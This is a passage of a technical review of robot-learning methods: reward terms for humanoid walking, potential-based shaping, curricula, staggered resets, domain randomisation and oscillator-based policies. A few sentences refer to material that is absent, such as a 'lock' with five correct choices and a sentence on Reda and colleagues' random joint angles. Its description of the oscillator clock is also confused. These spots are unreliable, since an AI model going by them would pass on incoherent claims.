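| Waist posture | Same | −1.0 | 1 joint off by 0.05 | −0.05 |
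| Hip posture (sideways and twisting) | Same | −1.0 | 4 joints off by 0.05 | −0.2 |
| Unwanted contacts | Number of parts, other than the ankles, touching something | −1.0 | None | 0 |

The weights alone are a poor guide to which terms matter, because the terms have different units. In the example, the largest penalty comes from hip joints that are 3 degrees away from their default angles. The energy penalty is almost zero. Its power value of 147 watts is the only realistic figure in the example, calculated from the energy that Choi and colleagues' baseline policy used at this speed. Cutting power use by a tenth would raise the reward by 0.0003 per step, while one more degree of error at each of the four hip joints would lower it by 0.07.

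Choi and colleagues also tried penalising positive work (energy the motors put into the motion) much more heavily, but only early in training. With five seeds, this lowered the energy used per metre at 1 metre per second by about 6%, compared with runs that lacked only this penalty. The penalty had faded out well before training ended, so both sets of runs finished with the same reward function, but the early penalty had steered the robot towards a lower-energy gait that it then kept.

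The energy term is zero at a joint that isn't moving, so it doesn't penalise standing on bent knees. *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalises squared torque as well as power, so holding a crouch lowers the reward. The action-change and acceleration terms discourage jitter. When the command is close to zero, Choi and colleagues double the weights on action change and posture so that the robot stands still.

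The example robot earns 1.68 per step. A robot that ignores the command and stands still in the default pose earns 1.17. It gets almost nothing for velocity, but it gets the full 1.0 for not turning, plus the survival bonus, and incurs no penalties. When the command is to walk straight, the turning-rate term therefore acts as a second survival bonus, more than six times as large as the actual one.

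Heavy penalties make this trap worse. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) added a penalty for large actions to simulated control tasks. When they raised its weight, ordinary TD3 agents often learned to avoid the penalty and ignored the task. Agents that first learned the task from its reward alone, then switched to the full reward, did better, and their advantage grew with the penalty's weight.

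### How wide to make the velocity reward

The 0.25 in the tracking terms is the square of a tracking width, $\sigma = 0.5$. For a velocity error $e$, the reward is $\exp(-e^2/\sigma^2)$. Its slope gives the pull towards the target speed, meaning how fast the reward rises as the error shrinks:

$$\frac{2e}{\sigma^2}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{e^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

| Width $\sigma$ | Reward for standing still when told to walk at 1 m/s | Pull at an error of 1 m/s | Pull at 0.5 m/s | Pull at 0.1 m/s |
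|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 2.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.15 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 0.71 | 0.135 | 0.54 | 1.21 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

With a narrow width, the reward changes steeply with speed when the robot is close to the right speed and hardly at all when it is standing still. The reward is steepest at an error of $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.35 metres per second for $\sigma = 0.5$. At that width, a stationary robot told to walk at 2 metres per second would gain almost no reward by speeding up slightly. In their forward-walking experiments, Choi and colleagues start with commands of up to 0.5 metres per second and raise the limit towards 2 as the robot improves, so the error stays in the range where the slope is useful.

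The width also affects the final policy. Suppose that walking 1 metre per second faster adds 0.1 in penalties. The best policy then walks too slowly by about $0.1 \times \sigma^2/2$, the error at which the slope of the tracking reward has dropped to 0.1. This is about 0.01 metres per second with $\sigma = 0.5$ and about 0.05 with $\sigma = 1$.

The table includes the 0.71 row because papers use $\sigma$ differently. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) also gives $\sigma = 0.5$, but divides by $\sigma$ rather than $\sigma^2$. A reader who copied the number from one paper into the other's formula would change the reward for standing still by a factor of seven.

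### Foot timing

None of the 14 terms specifies when the feet should land. Pan and colleagues specify this with a clock that assigns each foot a time in the air (swing) and on the ground (stance). One term penalises vertical force on a foot that should be in the air, and another penalises sliding by a foot that should be on the ground. Each has a weight of −5, compared with 5 for each of the two tracking terms. The designer chooses the rhythm, and the policy receives the clock as an input.

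The robot maker Menlo does not use a gait clock for its Asimov humanoid. According to the *Reward Design* chapter of Menlo's documentation, Asimov's proportions and limited ankle range differ from those of other robots, so the policy should find its own gait. Menlo instead rewards the time the feet spend in the air, with a weight of 0.5, because the robot might otherwise shuffle.

Rewards with fewer terms allow more odd behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write the reward, and also examines the hand-written rewards of HumanoidBench. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the hand-written reward, and two of the paper's authors, acting as raters, judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies earned about as much, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place.

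### Shaping that leaves the optimal policy alone

Posture and foot-timing terms help the robot learn, but they also change what it is learning to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when extra rewards avoid this. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. For every move from state $s$ to state $s'$, add the reward

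$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The theorem states that the optimal policies stay the same.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode that starts in $s_0$:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, and the last remaining positive term shrinks to zero because of discounting, provided $\Phi$ is bounded. The total therefore depends only on where the episode started. Every policy's return from $s_0$ shifts by the same amount, so the policies' ranking doesn't change.

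Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can make the learner prefer a worse policy in some environment unless one assumes more about that environment. In a 1998 case, a simulated cyclist received a reward for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on the inward half of each loop. If the reward had been based on a potential that rises near the goal, the cyclist would have lost about as much on the outward half as it gained on the inward half.

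If an episode ends with a fall at step $T$, the discounted sum of shaping rewards stops early and leaves $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ uncancelled, which depends on the policy. Setting the potential after a fall to 0 removes this term. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a survival bonus of 0.15 per step is the shaping reward produced by a constant potential of −15, since 0.99 × (−15) + 15 = 0.15. To keep the optimal policy unchanged, the designer would also have to give the robot a reward of 15 when it falls, to make up for the bonuses it will miss. Designers leave this reward out because the bonus is meant to discourage falling.

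The common terms then sort as follows:

| Term | Can it change the optimal policy? |
|---|---|
| The factor of 0.02 on the whole sum | No |
| Height, tilt or posture, as a potential difference | No, if the potential after a fall is 0 |
| Height, tilt or posture, paid at every step | Yes |
| Survival bonus | Only if falls end episodes |
| One-off penalty for falling | Yes |
| Torque, energy, joint velocity, action change | Yes |
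| Foot timing, time in the air | Yes |

Summing a reward term over one full stride is a quick test of whether it is potential-based. A walking robot ends the stride in nearly the same pose it started in, so without discounting a potential-based term sums to about zero, whereas torque penalties and foot-timing terms do not. Choi and colleagues use only direct terms, not potential-based ones, so each can shift the gait away from the one that tracks velocity best. This is deliberate for the action penalties, because a gait that damages the motors is useless even if it tracks the command well.

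Jeon and colleagues tested the theory on the MIT Humanoid, using a policy that controlled its ten leg joints. They trained it with a basic reward, then with three extra terms (trunk orientation, height, and leg posture) added directly, and then with the same three terms as potential differences, with ten training runs for each version. Learning was only slightly faster with potentials. But when they varied the weights from a tenth to ten times their tuned values, the potential version kept working over a much wider range, while heavier direct terms made the robot pursue the extra reward at the expense of running. The direct height reward also held the trunk at 0.596 metres, close to its 0.60-metre target, whereas the robot ran with its trunk at 0.639 metres when the height term was a potential.

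The robots trained on the basic reward alone ran with their legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues think this stance helped the robots stay upright early in training and then persisted. Adding potential-based reward terms corrected it, although in theory these terms don't change which policy is optimal. Training on the basic reward alone therefore presumably got stuck in a suboptimal policy.

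Their potentials weren't quite those of the theorem, however. With the proper discount, training was unstable, so they used $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ and kept 0.99 for everything else. The difference is easy to work out:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = [0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)] + 0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

The bracket is a true potential term, and the remainder is a direct reward at 1% strength. The orientation term had a weight of 5 in the direct version, so this remainder is 500 times weaker. This form gives up the guarantee but keeps the bias very small. With the proper discount, a robot that holds a perfect posture receives $-0.01\,\Phi$ at every step, and this small penalty may explain the instability.

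### STRIDE: a reward from acceleration

All of the velocity rewards above need the robot's true speed, so they are hard to use for training on a real robot. *STRIDE* computes its task reward from the inertial measurement unit (IMU), a sensor in the trunk that measures acceleration and rotation. It does so in four steps:

1. A reference speed $v^r$ climbs towards the commanded speed at no more than 0.75 m/s².
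2. The program adds up the measured accelerations to get an estimate $\hat v$ of the robot's speed.
3. From the gap $e = v^r - \hat v$, it computes a goal acceleration $g$, which is 4 times the gap plus a correction that grows while the gap persists, capped at 0.75.
4. It smooths the goal and the measured acceleration $\alpha$ over about a quarter of a second and pays

$$r^{\text{acc}} = \frac{\alpha\,(2g - \alpha)}{0.75^2}.$$

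The numerator equals $g^2 - (\alpha - g)^2$, so it is highest when the robot accelerates exactly as commanded. A robot that stands still gets zero.

The formula is close to a potential. Leave out the smoothing, the correction and the cap, and suppose the reference speed has stopped changing. Then $g = 4e$, and accelerating at $\alpha$ closes the gap at the rate $\alpha$, so $2g\alpha$ is the rate at which $-4e^2$ rises. The reward therefore pays for progress in the potential $\Phi = -4e^2$ and subtracts a penalty, $\alpha^2$, for changing speed. Speeding up and slowing down repeatedly earns nothing overall, but neither does walking steadily. A second term pays for that:

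$$r^{\text{hold}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat v - v^r)^2}{0.25\,(v^c)^2}\right),$$

where $v^c$ is the commanded speed. The width grows with the command, so standing still earns 0.018 whether the robot should be walking slowly or fast. The full reward also contains a penalty for falling and a few terms for posture, turning and smoothness.

The experiments used simulated G1 and Booster T1 humanoids, commanded to walk forward at 0.5 metres per second. Each run had one robot and 83 minutes of experience. The learning algorithm reuses stored data. Stiff joints and training on mirror images of half the stored steps speed up learning. A robot counted as walking once its episodes lasted at least 500 of 600 steps and its average speed reached 0.4 metres per second. The table gives the average time to reach that point and the average number of falls in training.

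| Setting | G1 time | G1 falls | T1 time | T1 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13 min | 443 | 13 min | 437 |
| No mirror images | 21 min | 646 | 18 min | 583 |
| Softer joints | 22 min | 689 | 66 min | 2,567 |
| Softer joints, no mirror images | 49 min (4 of 7 runs) | 1,942 | 82 min (1 of 3 runs) | 3,250 |
| Same, with twice as many updates per step | 30 min | 855 | 53 min | 2,108 |

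Most settings had only two runs per robot. All the comparisons use the acceleration reward, so they measure only the effects of the two aids and the number of updates. It remains unknown how much faster or slower the robots would learn from a true velocity reward.

The simulated IMU had no noise or bias. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² would add up to an error of 0.6 m/s in the speed estimate over a 12-second episode, more than the commanded speed. *STRIDE* acknowledges that real sensor errors would accumulate in the hold reward, and leaves tests on the physical robots for later.

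### How people choose the terms

Researchers mostly choose rewards by trying one, watching the result and adjusting. In a survey of 24 experts by Booth, Knox and colleagues, published in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), 92% had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reported the same of all eight research teams that described their process.

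Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small grid world. An agent has to eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The researchers trained a simple learner with each of 5,196 such rewards, ranked the rewards by how much the agent ate, and repeated this with different discount factors. The rankings for different discounts correlated at 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For 107 rewards that people had written, correlations between pairs of algorithms ran from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. Each score averaged only ten runs, so noise would lower the correlations somewhat, but it wouldn't explain the gap between 232,055 and 107.

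They also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to write a reward and choose an algorithm for this task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had abandoned a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. The test is fairly strict, since a participant may have cared about only one algorithm.

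Sixteen of the 30 final reward functions had the wrong optimal policy in at least one layout. Most participants had rated how good each state was without considering what the ratings would add up to over time. One gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed and thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the order of the states looks sensible. A walking robot's reward has the same flaw when the survival bonus makes standing still the best policy.

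Better feedback may help people tune reward weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's preferred clip in each pair, and the return their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw a single score for how well the returns agreed with the expert's preferences, a measure introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). If the returns agree with the expert on 12 pairs and disagree on 3, the score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

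Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% of the time in the group without it. The groups were very small, and one complete success and four complete failures would produce the 20%. People with the score still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for people without it.

### Whether reward tuning is the bottleneck

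Menlo, by contrast, writes in its documentation that "reward design was not the main bottleneck". It reports that changing the reward did not by itself get Asimov's walking policy to work on the real robot. That took a better model of the motors, more realistic timing of the sensor readings, inputs that the real robot could supply, and respect for the limits of its controllers.

Menlo, however, started from reward terms that other teams had already tuned by trial and error for similar humanoids. It then adapted them to its own hardware by setting tight tolerances at the ankles, adding penalties for trunk rotation because the robot's stance is narrow, and penalizing ground forces above about 350 newtons. The claim is more convincing about what to fix next once a team has a decent reward than about rewards in general.

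SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that reuses stored experience, had consistently lagged behind PPO in large-scale robot simulation, and some earlier attempts to close the gap had relied on rewards written for the task. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) kept the rewards that others had designed for PPO and changed the algorithm instead. It used tighter action ranges, less initial exploration noise, correct handling of time-outs, and value targets computed over several steps. With one set of settings, SAC then matched PPO on rough terrain across seven simulated four-legged and humanoid robots.

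This seems to contradict Booth and colleagues, who found that how well a reward works with one algorithm does little to predict how well it works with another. But Sabatini and colleagues adapted the algorithm until it worked with the rewards, rather than swapping one algorithm for another. Their experiments also compared learning in simulation, while Menlo's claim concerns the move to hardware. A direct test of that claim would change the motor model with the reward fixed, then the reward with the motor model fixed, and run the resulting policies on the same robot. Menlo's chapter reports no such trials.

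## Starting states, terrain order and randomised physics in robot training

Besides its reward, a walking robot's training depends on where episodes start, what terrain the robot meets and in what order, and how much the simulated physics varies. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) brought together much of the approach to these choices used today.

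### Thousands of robots on one graphics card

Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, side by side on one graphics card. All the copies share one policy, and training repeats a short cycle:

1. Every robot walks for 24 decisions, about half a second.
2. PPO updates the policy on the resulting 98,304 samples.
3. The robots carry on from wherever they were, now with the updated policy.

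After 1,500 training cycles, the policy climbed and descended 20-centimetre stairs almost every time. Training took under 20 minutes and covered 34 days of simulated walking. Earlier policies for rough ground had taken 12 to 120 hours to train.

Training worked best with 2,048 to 4,096 robots. At a fixed batch size, more robots means fewer consecutive steps from each. Learning suffered once each robot supplied less than about half a second of experience, because PPO's estimates need rewards from several steps in a row. With few robots, each one supplies a long run of nearly identical samples, and performance slowly dropped.

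An episode lasts at most 20 seconds. The robot starts in the middle of an 8-metre square of terrain, with a random speed and heading to follow. Every 10 seconds the simulator shoves it, changing its forward and sideways velocities by up to 1 metre per second each. Floor friction varies between robots, and the simulator adds noise to the measurements the policy receives.

The basic method has changed little. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach as PPO in simulation, with target joint angles as actions, a measured model of the motors, and randomised physics. *MUJICA* (2026), which trains a robot with both wheels and legs, still simulates 4,096 copies on one graphics card, and spreads them over a grid with 20 levels of difficulty. Each row has its own terrain and task, one of which is getting up after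 a fall. *mjlab* (2026), an open training framework, includes a walking task whose terrain gets harder in the same way. *UniLab* (2026) also widens the range of commanded speeds for a humanoid on rough ground, scaling them by 0.5 at first and by up to 1 later.

### Starting in the middle of a motion

Starting every episode in much the same state works for walking, because even a clumsy robot soon reaches most phases of a stride, but it works poorly for a backflip. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to copy recorded human motions, with a reward that compares the character's pose at each moment with the recording. A character that always starts on its feet has to perform a well-coordinated jump before it discovers that a full rotation is rewarded. Until it can land, jumping also brings less reward than staying upright, so training discourages the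 flip.

Their solution, reference state initialisation, picks a random moment in the recording and starts the episode with the character in that pose, moving at the recorded speeds. Some episodes begin with the character upside down in mid-air, and others begin just before touchdown. The late starts are the easiest to learn from. Once the character can land, the states just before landing become more valuable, and this value spreads back to the take-off. The lock that starts with five correct choices already made works on the same principle.

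Every pose in a recording is part of a motion that leads to a high return, but the random joint angles that Reda and colleagues tried may sometimes have put the robot in a pose it couldn't recover from.

Peng and colleagues compared the two kinds of start on four motions. A score of 1 is the highest possible.

| Motion | Random starts along the recording | Fixed start |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 |
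| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 |
| Spinkick | 0.848 | 0.858 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 |

Every test began from a fixed state, which favours policies trained that way, yet those policies never outscored the others by more than 0.01. The backflip scores also greatly understate the difference. The character trained from a fixed start never learned to flip, but it still got 92% of the other policy's score by making a small backward hop and staying upright. Most of these results come from a single training run, although Peng and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent when they repeated runs. Ending episodes when the character fell mattered even more for the flips.

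### Promotion and demotion on rough ground

A robot learning to climb stairs has no recording to start from, so the designer makes the stairs low at first. Rudin and colleagues' curriculum works like the levels of a video game:

1. The program assigns each robot a type of terrain and a level. On stairs, the level sets the height of the steps, from 5 to 20 centimetres. On slopes, it sets the angle, up to 25 degrees.
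2. A robot that walks off the edge of its square moves up a level for its next episode.
3. A robot that covers less than half the distance its commanded speed calls for moves down a level.
4. A robot that completes the top level goes to a random level.

The edge of the terrain is 4 metres from the starting point. A robot told to walk at 0.3 metres per second should cover 6 metres in 20 seconds. It moves down a level if it covers less than 3 metres, up if it covers more than 4, and otherwise stays. At 0.75 metres per second, half the required distance is 7.5 metres, which is beyond the edge. If reaching the edge takes priority, every robot with this command moves either up or down. At 0.1 metres per second, a robot that follows its command perfectly covers only 2 metres, so it cannot move up. In practice, then, the curriculum depends mostly on robots with faster commands.

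The fourth rule keeps easy ground in the training data so that the policy doesn't forget how to cross it. The robots' levels also track training progress. After 500 updates the robots could cross slopes and walk down stairs, but climbing stairs took longer. By 1,000 updates they had reached the top level on every terrain.

Rudin and colleagues say that starting on easier terrain is essential, but they report no run that started on the hardest terrain. When they compared different numbers of robots, they turned the curriculum off, lowered the maximum step height and trained on the full range of terrain from the start, and the policies still learned. Whether a robot needs a curriculum therefore seems to depend on how hard the hardest terrain is.

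### A curriculum for pushing

A clearer test comes from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*. They wanted the Unitree G1 humanoid to push and pull heavy carts while walking. In training, the policy receives a target force, and the simulator pushes on the robot's trunk with an equal and opposite force. The largest target rises by 2 newtons at a time, up to 50, after a stretch of walking that meets four conditions:

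- The average error in forward and sideways speed is below 0.3 metres per second.
- The average error in turning rate is below 0.45 radians per second.
- The robot has travelled more than 4 metres.
- The target force was at its current maximum.

With the curriculum, training converged by iteration 8,000. Without it, the program drew force targets uniformly between 0 and 50 newtons from the start, and training had not converged when it ended at iteration 15,000. Xiao and colleagues explain that, without the curriculum, the robot had to deal with the forces before it could walk.

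By the end of training, the robot with the curriculum had the harder task. Its targets averaged 35 newtons at the final maximum, while those of the robot without a curriculum averaged 25. The curriculum sets the target to zero 10% of the time, to the current maximum 50% of the time, and to a random value in between for the rest. The order of the tasks must therefore have mattered more than their average difficulty.

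The mixture also helps prevent forgetting. When Xiao and colleagues kept the curriculum but dropped the mixture, the policy specialised in large forces, and the robot walked worse when it had nothing to push. Rudin and colleagues send their most successful robots back to random levels for the same reason.

### Learning which terrain is hard

Both curricula need a designer who can say what makes a task harder. Step height and force are obvious choices, but a map of scattered blocks and platforms has no such number. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain*, have a network learn it. A task in their method is a path of waypoints across the map, and the curriculum repeats four steps:

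1. The current policy tries randomly chosen paths, and the program records which segments it fails.
2. A network learns to predict the chance of failure from the heights of the ground along a segment and the one before it.
3. A search shifts waypoints at random until it finds paths of moderate predicted difficulty.
4. The policy trains on those paths.

As the policy improves, the network assigns the same path a lower difficulty, so the search moves to harder terrain. It chose flat areas and low platforms early in training, and the edges of tall platforms later.

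Liu and colleagues compared this method with training on random paths and with a hand-designed curriculum from an earlier project, Extreme Parkour. On an unstructured map with obstacles up to 0.6 metres high, their policy completed 94.6% of randomly sampled paths, compared with 35.2% for the policy trained on random paths. The method needs an accurate prediction network. A version that predicted failure from raw, uncompressed height data classified 67% of segments correctly instead of 92.5%, and the resulting policy completed only 47% of paths.

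They then trained all three policies on the map that Extreme Parkour's designers built and tested them at the highest difficulty. The policy trained on random paths failed every time.

| Obstacle | Hand-designed, 5,000 epochs | Hand-designed, 50,000 epochs | Learned, 5,000 epochs | Learned, 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 94% | 82% | 18% | 98% |
| Gaps | 78% | 30% | 24% | 96% |
| Hurdles | 93% | 89% | 72% | 96% |
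| Parkour | 81% | 62% | 4% | 47% |
| Average | 86.5% | 65.75% | 29.5% | 84.25% |

Liu and colleagues stress the final averages, where the learned curriculum leads by 18.5 percentage points. But the hand-designed curriculum did better at 5,000 epochs than the learned one did at 50,000, so saving that early policy would have given the better result on these tests. The parkour obstacles require a particular manoeuvre, which the hand-drawn paths demonstrate and the search rarely found.

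The later decline of the hand-designed policy supports Liu and colleagues' view that it had adapted too closely to a few fixed paths. When they tested step climbing from many directions, at heights within the training range, the hand-designed policy succeeded 59% of the time and the policy with the learned curriculum succeeded 98%.

### Why robots shouldn't all restart together

Running thousands of copies of the environment in parallel creates a bias unrelated to the task. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) illustrates this with a robot arm that has to stack one cube on another. An episode lasts 100 steps, and PPO updates the policy after every 8. If all copies start together, the first batch contains only steps 1 to 8, when the arm is still reaching for the cube, and the next contains only steps 9 to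 16. After about 13 updates, every copy restarts and the cycle repeats. Each batch is a poor sample of the whole task, and the network can forget the beginning while it trains on the end.

In a toy task with 40 stages, each with its own correct action, the error in the value estimates jumped to more than 80 every 40 updates, when all the parallel copies of the task restarted together. With restarts spread out, the error never exceeded 2.5. Accuracy fell on average 0.21 below its earlier best when the copies restarted together, and 0.015 when the restarts were spread out.

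The remedy is to divide the copies into groups and run each group forward by a different number of steps before training begins, so that every batch contains all parts of the task. The table gives the number of simulation steps, in millions, that the cube-stacking policy needed to reach a 75% success rate, averaged over three runs.

| Steps per copy between updates | Restarting together | Staggered |
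|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | Never | Never |
| 8 | 35.8 | 16.2 |
| 16 | 18.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 | 24.1 | 23.2 |
| 64 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| 100 | 49.6 | 49.6 |

Staggering restarts more than halved the data needed at 8 steps but made little difference at 16 or more. The savings in training time look larger but are less reliable. At 16 steps, copies that restarted together needed only 8% more data yet took about twice as long (31.5 minutes against 15.3), and their times varied widely between runs.

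Staggering restarts also made extra copies more useful. When all copies restarted together, training on cube stacking stopped getting faster beyond about 1,000 copies, and training a humanoid to carry a box got much slower at 6,144. With staggered restarts, training time kept falling as Bharthulwar and colleagues increased the number of copies past 6,000.

On a humanoid walking task, staggering restarts made no difference. Robots that are learning to walk fall at unpredictable times, so their episodes soon become staggered anyway. Bharthulwar and colleagues add that some simulation software, including that of Rudin and colleagues, already staggers restarts, a detail the accompanying papers usually omit. Starting episodes at random points along a recording should mix the batch similarly, which may be another reason it helps imitation.

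### Randomising the physics

A simulated robot never matches the real one exactly. Domain randomisation gives each simulated copy slightly different physics, in the hope that the real robot's physics fall within the range. Researchers have randomised more quantities since 2021. Two humanoid examples are *SSR* (2026), on crossing difficult terrain, and *CrossBFM* (2026), on using one policy for several robots.

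| Quantity | Rudin and colleagues (2021) | *SSR* | *CrossBFM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor friction | 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.2 to 1.25 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Mass added to the trunk or pelvis | | −2 to 12.5 kg | −3 to 3 kg |
| Shift in its centre of mass | | Up to 10 cm | Up to 5 cm |
| Motor strength | | ±20% | ±20% |
| Delay before an action takes effect | | 0 to 2 decisions | 0 to 4 physics steps |
| Pushes | Every 10 s, up to 1 m/s | Every 12 s, up to 0.4 m/s | Every 1 to 3 s, up to 0.5 m/s |

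*CrossBFM* randomises everything except the pushes and sensor noise only once, when the simulation starts, so each copy of the robot keeps the same body throughout.

Starting states and curricula mostly affect how easily training finds a good policy. Randomised physics changes which policy is best, because the policy has to do well on average over many robots. For example, the most a robot can accelerate without slipping is the friction coefficient times gravity, which is about 2 m/s² at a coefficient of 0.2 and 7.8 m/s² at 0.8. If slipping means falling and the policy can't detect which floor it is on, it has to move gently everywhere. Frey and colleagues write that randomisation brings resilience "at the cost of optimality". As a partial remedy, they describe a policy that estimates the physical properties as it walks and adapts to them.

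Introducing rough terrain too early can also harm the style of movement. *HuMBLE* trains on flat ground for the first half of its main training phase and then roughens the terrain, so that the policy learns the human motions properly before it has to handle bumps.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, worked out what randomisation can't cover, however wide the ranges. The equation of motion for the robot's joints has terms for inertia, for forces caused by motion, for gravity and for contact with the ground. Randomising the physics changes each term a little. Moving all the changes to the right-hand side gives

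$$\bar M\ddot q + \bar C + \bar G + \bar\tau_{\text{contact}} = \tau_{\text{input}} + \tau_{\text{DR}},$$

where the terms with bars belong to the unchanged simulator. Every randomised robot is thus the standard robot with an extra torque, $\tau_{\text{DR}}$, at its joints. A motor at 90% strength, for example, adds −0.1 times the commanded torque. The extra torque can only take forms that the simulator's formulas allow. If a real gearbox resists more at some joint angles than at others, and the simulator has no formula for this, no choice of ranges will produce it.

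Cha and colleagues add the output of a small neural network to the joint torques. The network receives the robot's state, and its weights are randomised every episode, so the policy has to cope with many different distortions. On TOCABI, a 100-kilogram humanoid, they report better robustness than with ordinary randomisation, both in simulation and on the real robot.

### When a robot needs randomised physics

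*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) includes a policy trained with all randomisation and sensor noise switched off. In simulation, it survived about as often as the randomised policies and rode slightly slower, at 2.6 metres per second, so randomisation did not visibly hurt performance there. On the real bicycle, policies trained without randomisation shook violently and fell at once. The simulated scores did not reveal this problem because the policy trained without randomisation was also tested without it.

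Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, found the opposite for the Laikago, a four-legged robot. Their policies trotted and paced on the real robot without any randomisation. A trotting policy could carry about 9 extra kilograms and tolerate a delay of 17 milliseconds in simulation, compared with 10 kilograms and 16 milliseconds on the real robot. The robot's actual delay was usually below 4 milliseconds, and the manufacturer's figure for the trunk's mass is typically within 5%, so the policy could tolerate much larger errors than the simulator was likely to have. The real robot did worse than the simulated one in other tests, such as walking uphill (4 degrees against 11), and the researchers tested only one policy per gait on it.

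Another team had failed to transfer the same kinds of motion to the same robot without further adaptation. Xie and colleagues trace the difference to two design choices. The other team's controller had a stiffness of 220, compared with 40 in their own, and the other team's policy didn't observe the trunk's velocity. When Xie and colleagues raised their controller's stiffness to 160 or removed the trunk's velocity from their policy's observations, transfer failed, and randomisation alone didn't fix it. They also found that randomising quantities that didn't need it made policies more conservative with little gain in robustness.

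*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot's dynamics and motors as accurately as practical, then randomising only around what remains uncertain. *HuMBLE*, for example, randomises joint friction for the Atlas humanoid because the robot's ankle linkage tends to stick. The 2026 text also advises testing each policy both on the standard simulated robot and on physical settings left out of training. *CrossBFM* turns randomisation off for its evaluation, so its scores cover only the standard robot.

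## Policy networks: built-in rhythm, symmetry and size

Most of the robots described so far used a multilayer perceptron with two or three layers, in which every unit receives every output from the previous layer. This structure doesn't reflect that walking is rhythmic or that a robot's left side mirrors its right. A designer can build in these facts, and can also choose a general structure that doesn't depend on the robot's body but lets a much larger network train properly.

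### A rhythm inside the policy

Reda and colleagues supplied a clock as an extra input. An oscillator moves the clock into the policy, which keeps a phase for each leg and updates it from one decision to the next. Roboticists call a set of linked oscillators a central pattern generator, after the nerve circuits that drive rhythmic movement in animals. A common form changes the phase $\phi_i$ of leg $i$ at each time step $\Delta t$ by

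$$\Delta t\Big(\omega + \sum_j w\,\sin(\phi_j - \phi_i - \psi_{ij})\Big),$$

where $\omega$ sets the stride rate, $\psi_{ij}$ is the amount by which leg $j$ should lead leg $i$, and $w$ is the strength of the link between them. Suppose a two-legged robot's legs should be 180 degrees apart, but the right leg is only 150 degrees ahead of the left. The sine is 0.5 for the right leg and −0.5 for the left, so the right leg speeds up and the left slows down until the gap reaches 180 degrees. A small network turns the phases into joint commands. Even an untrained policy of this kind moves the legs in a repeating pattern, so the search starts among rhythmic movements.

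Training is difficult because each phase depends on all the earlier ones. The usual method traces the effect of a weight back through the whole sequence, multiplying by a factor at every step. Over 100 steps, a factor of 1.1 grows to about 14,000 and a factor of 0.9 shrinks to 0.00003, so updates explode or vanish. *Time-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Stateful Policies* (Al-Hafez, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by treating the policy's next internal state as a second action. The policy draws both the joint command and the next internal state with some random noise, and the value estimate learns which internal states lead to high returns. Each update then needs data from only one step, but the method adds noise.

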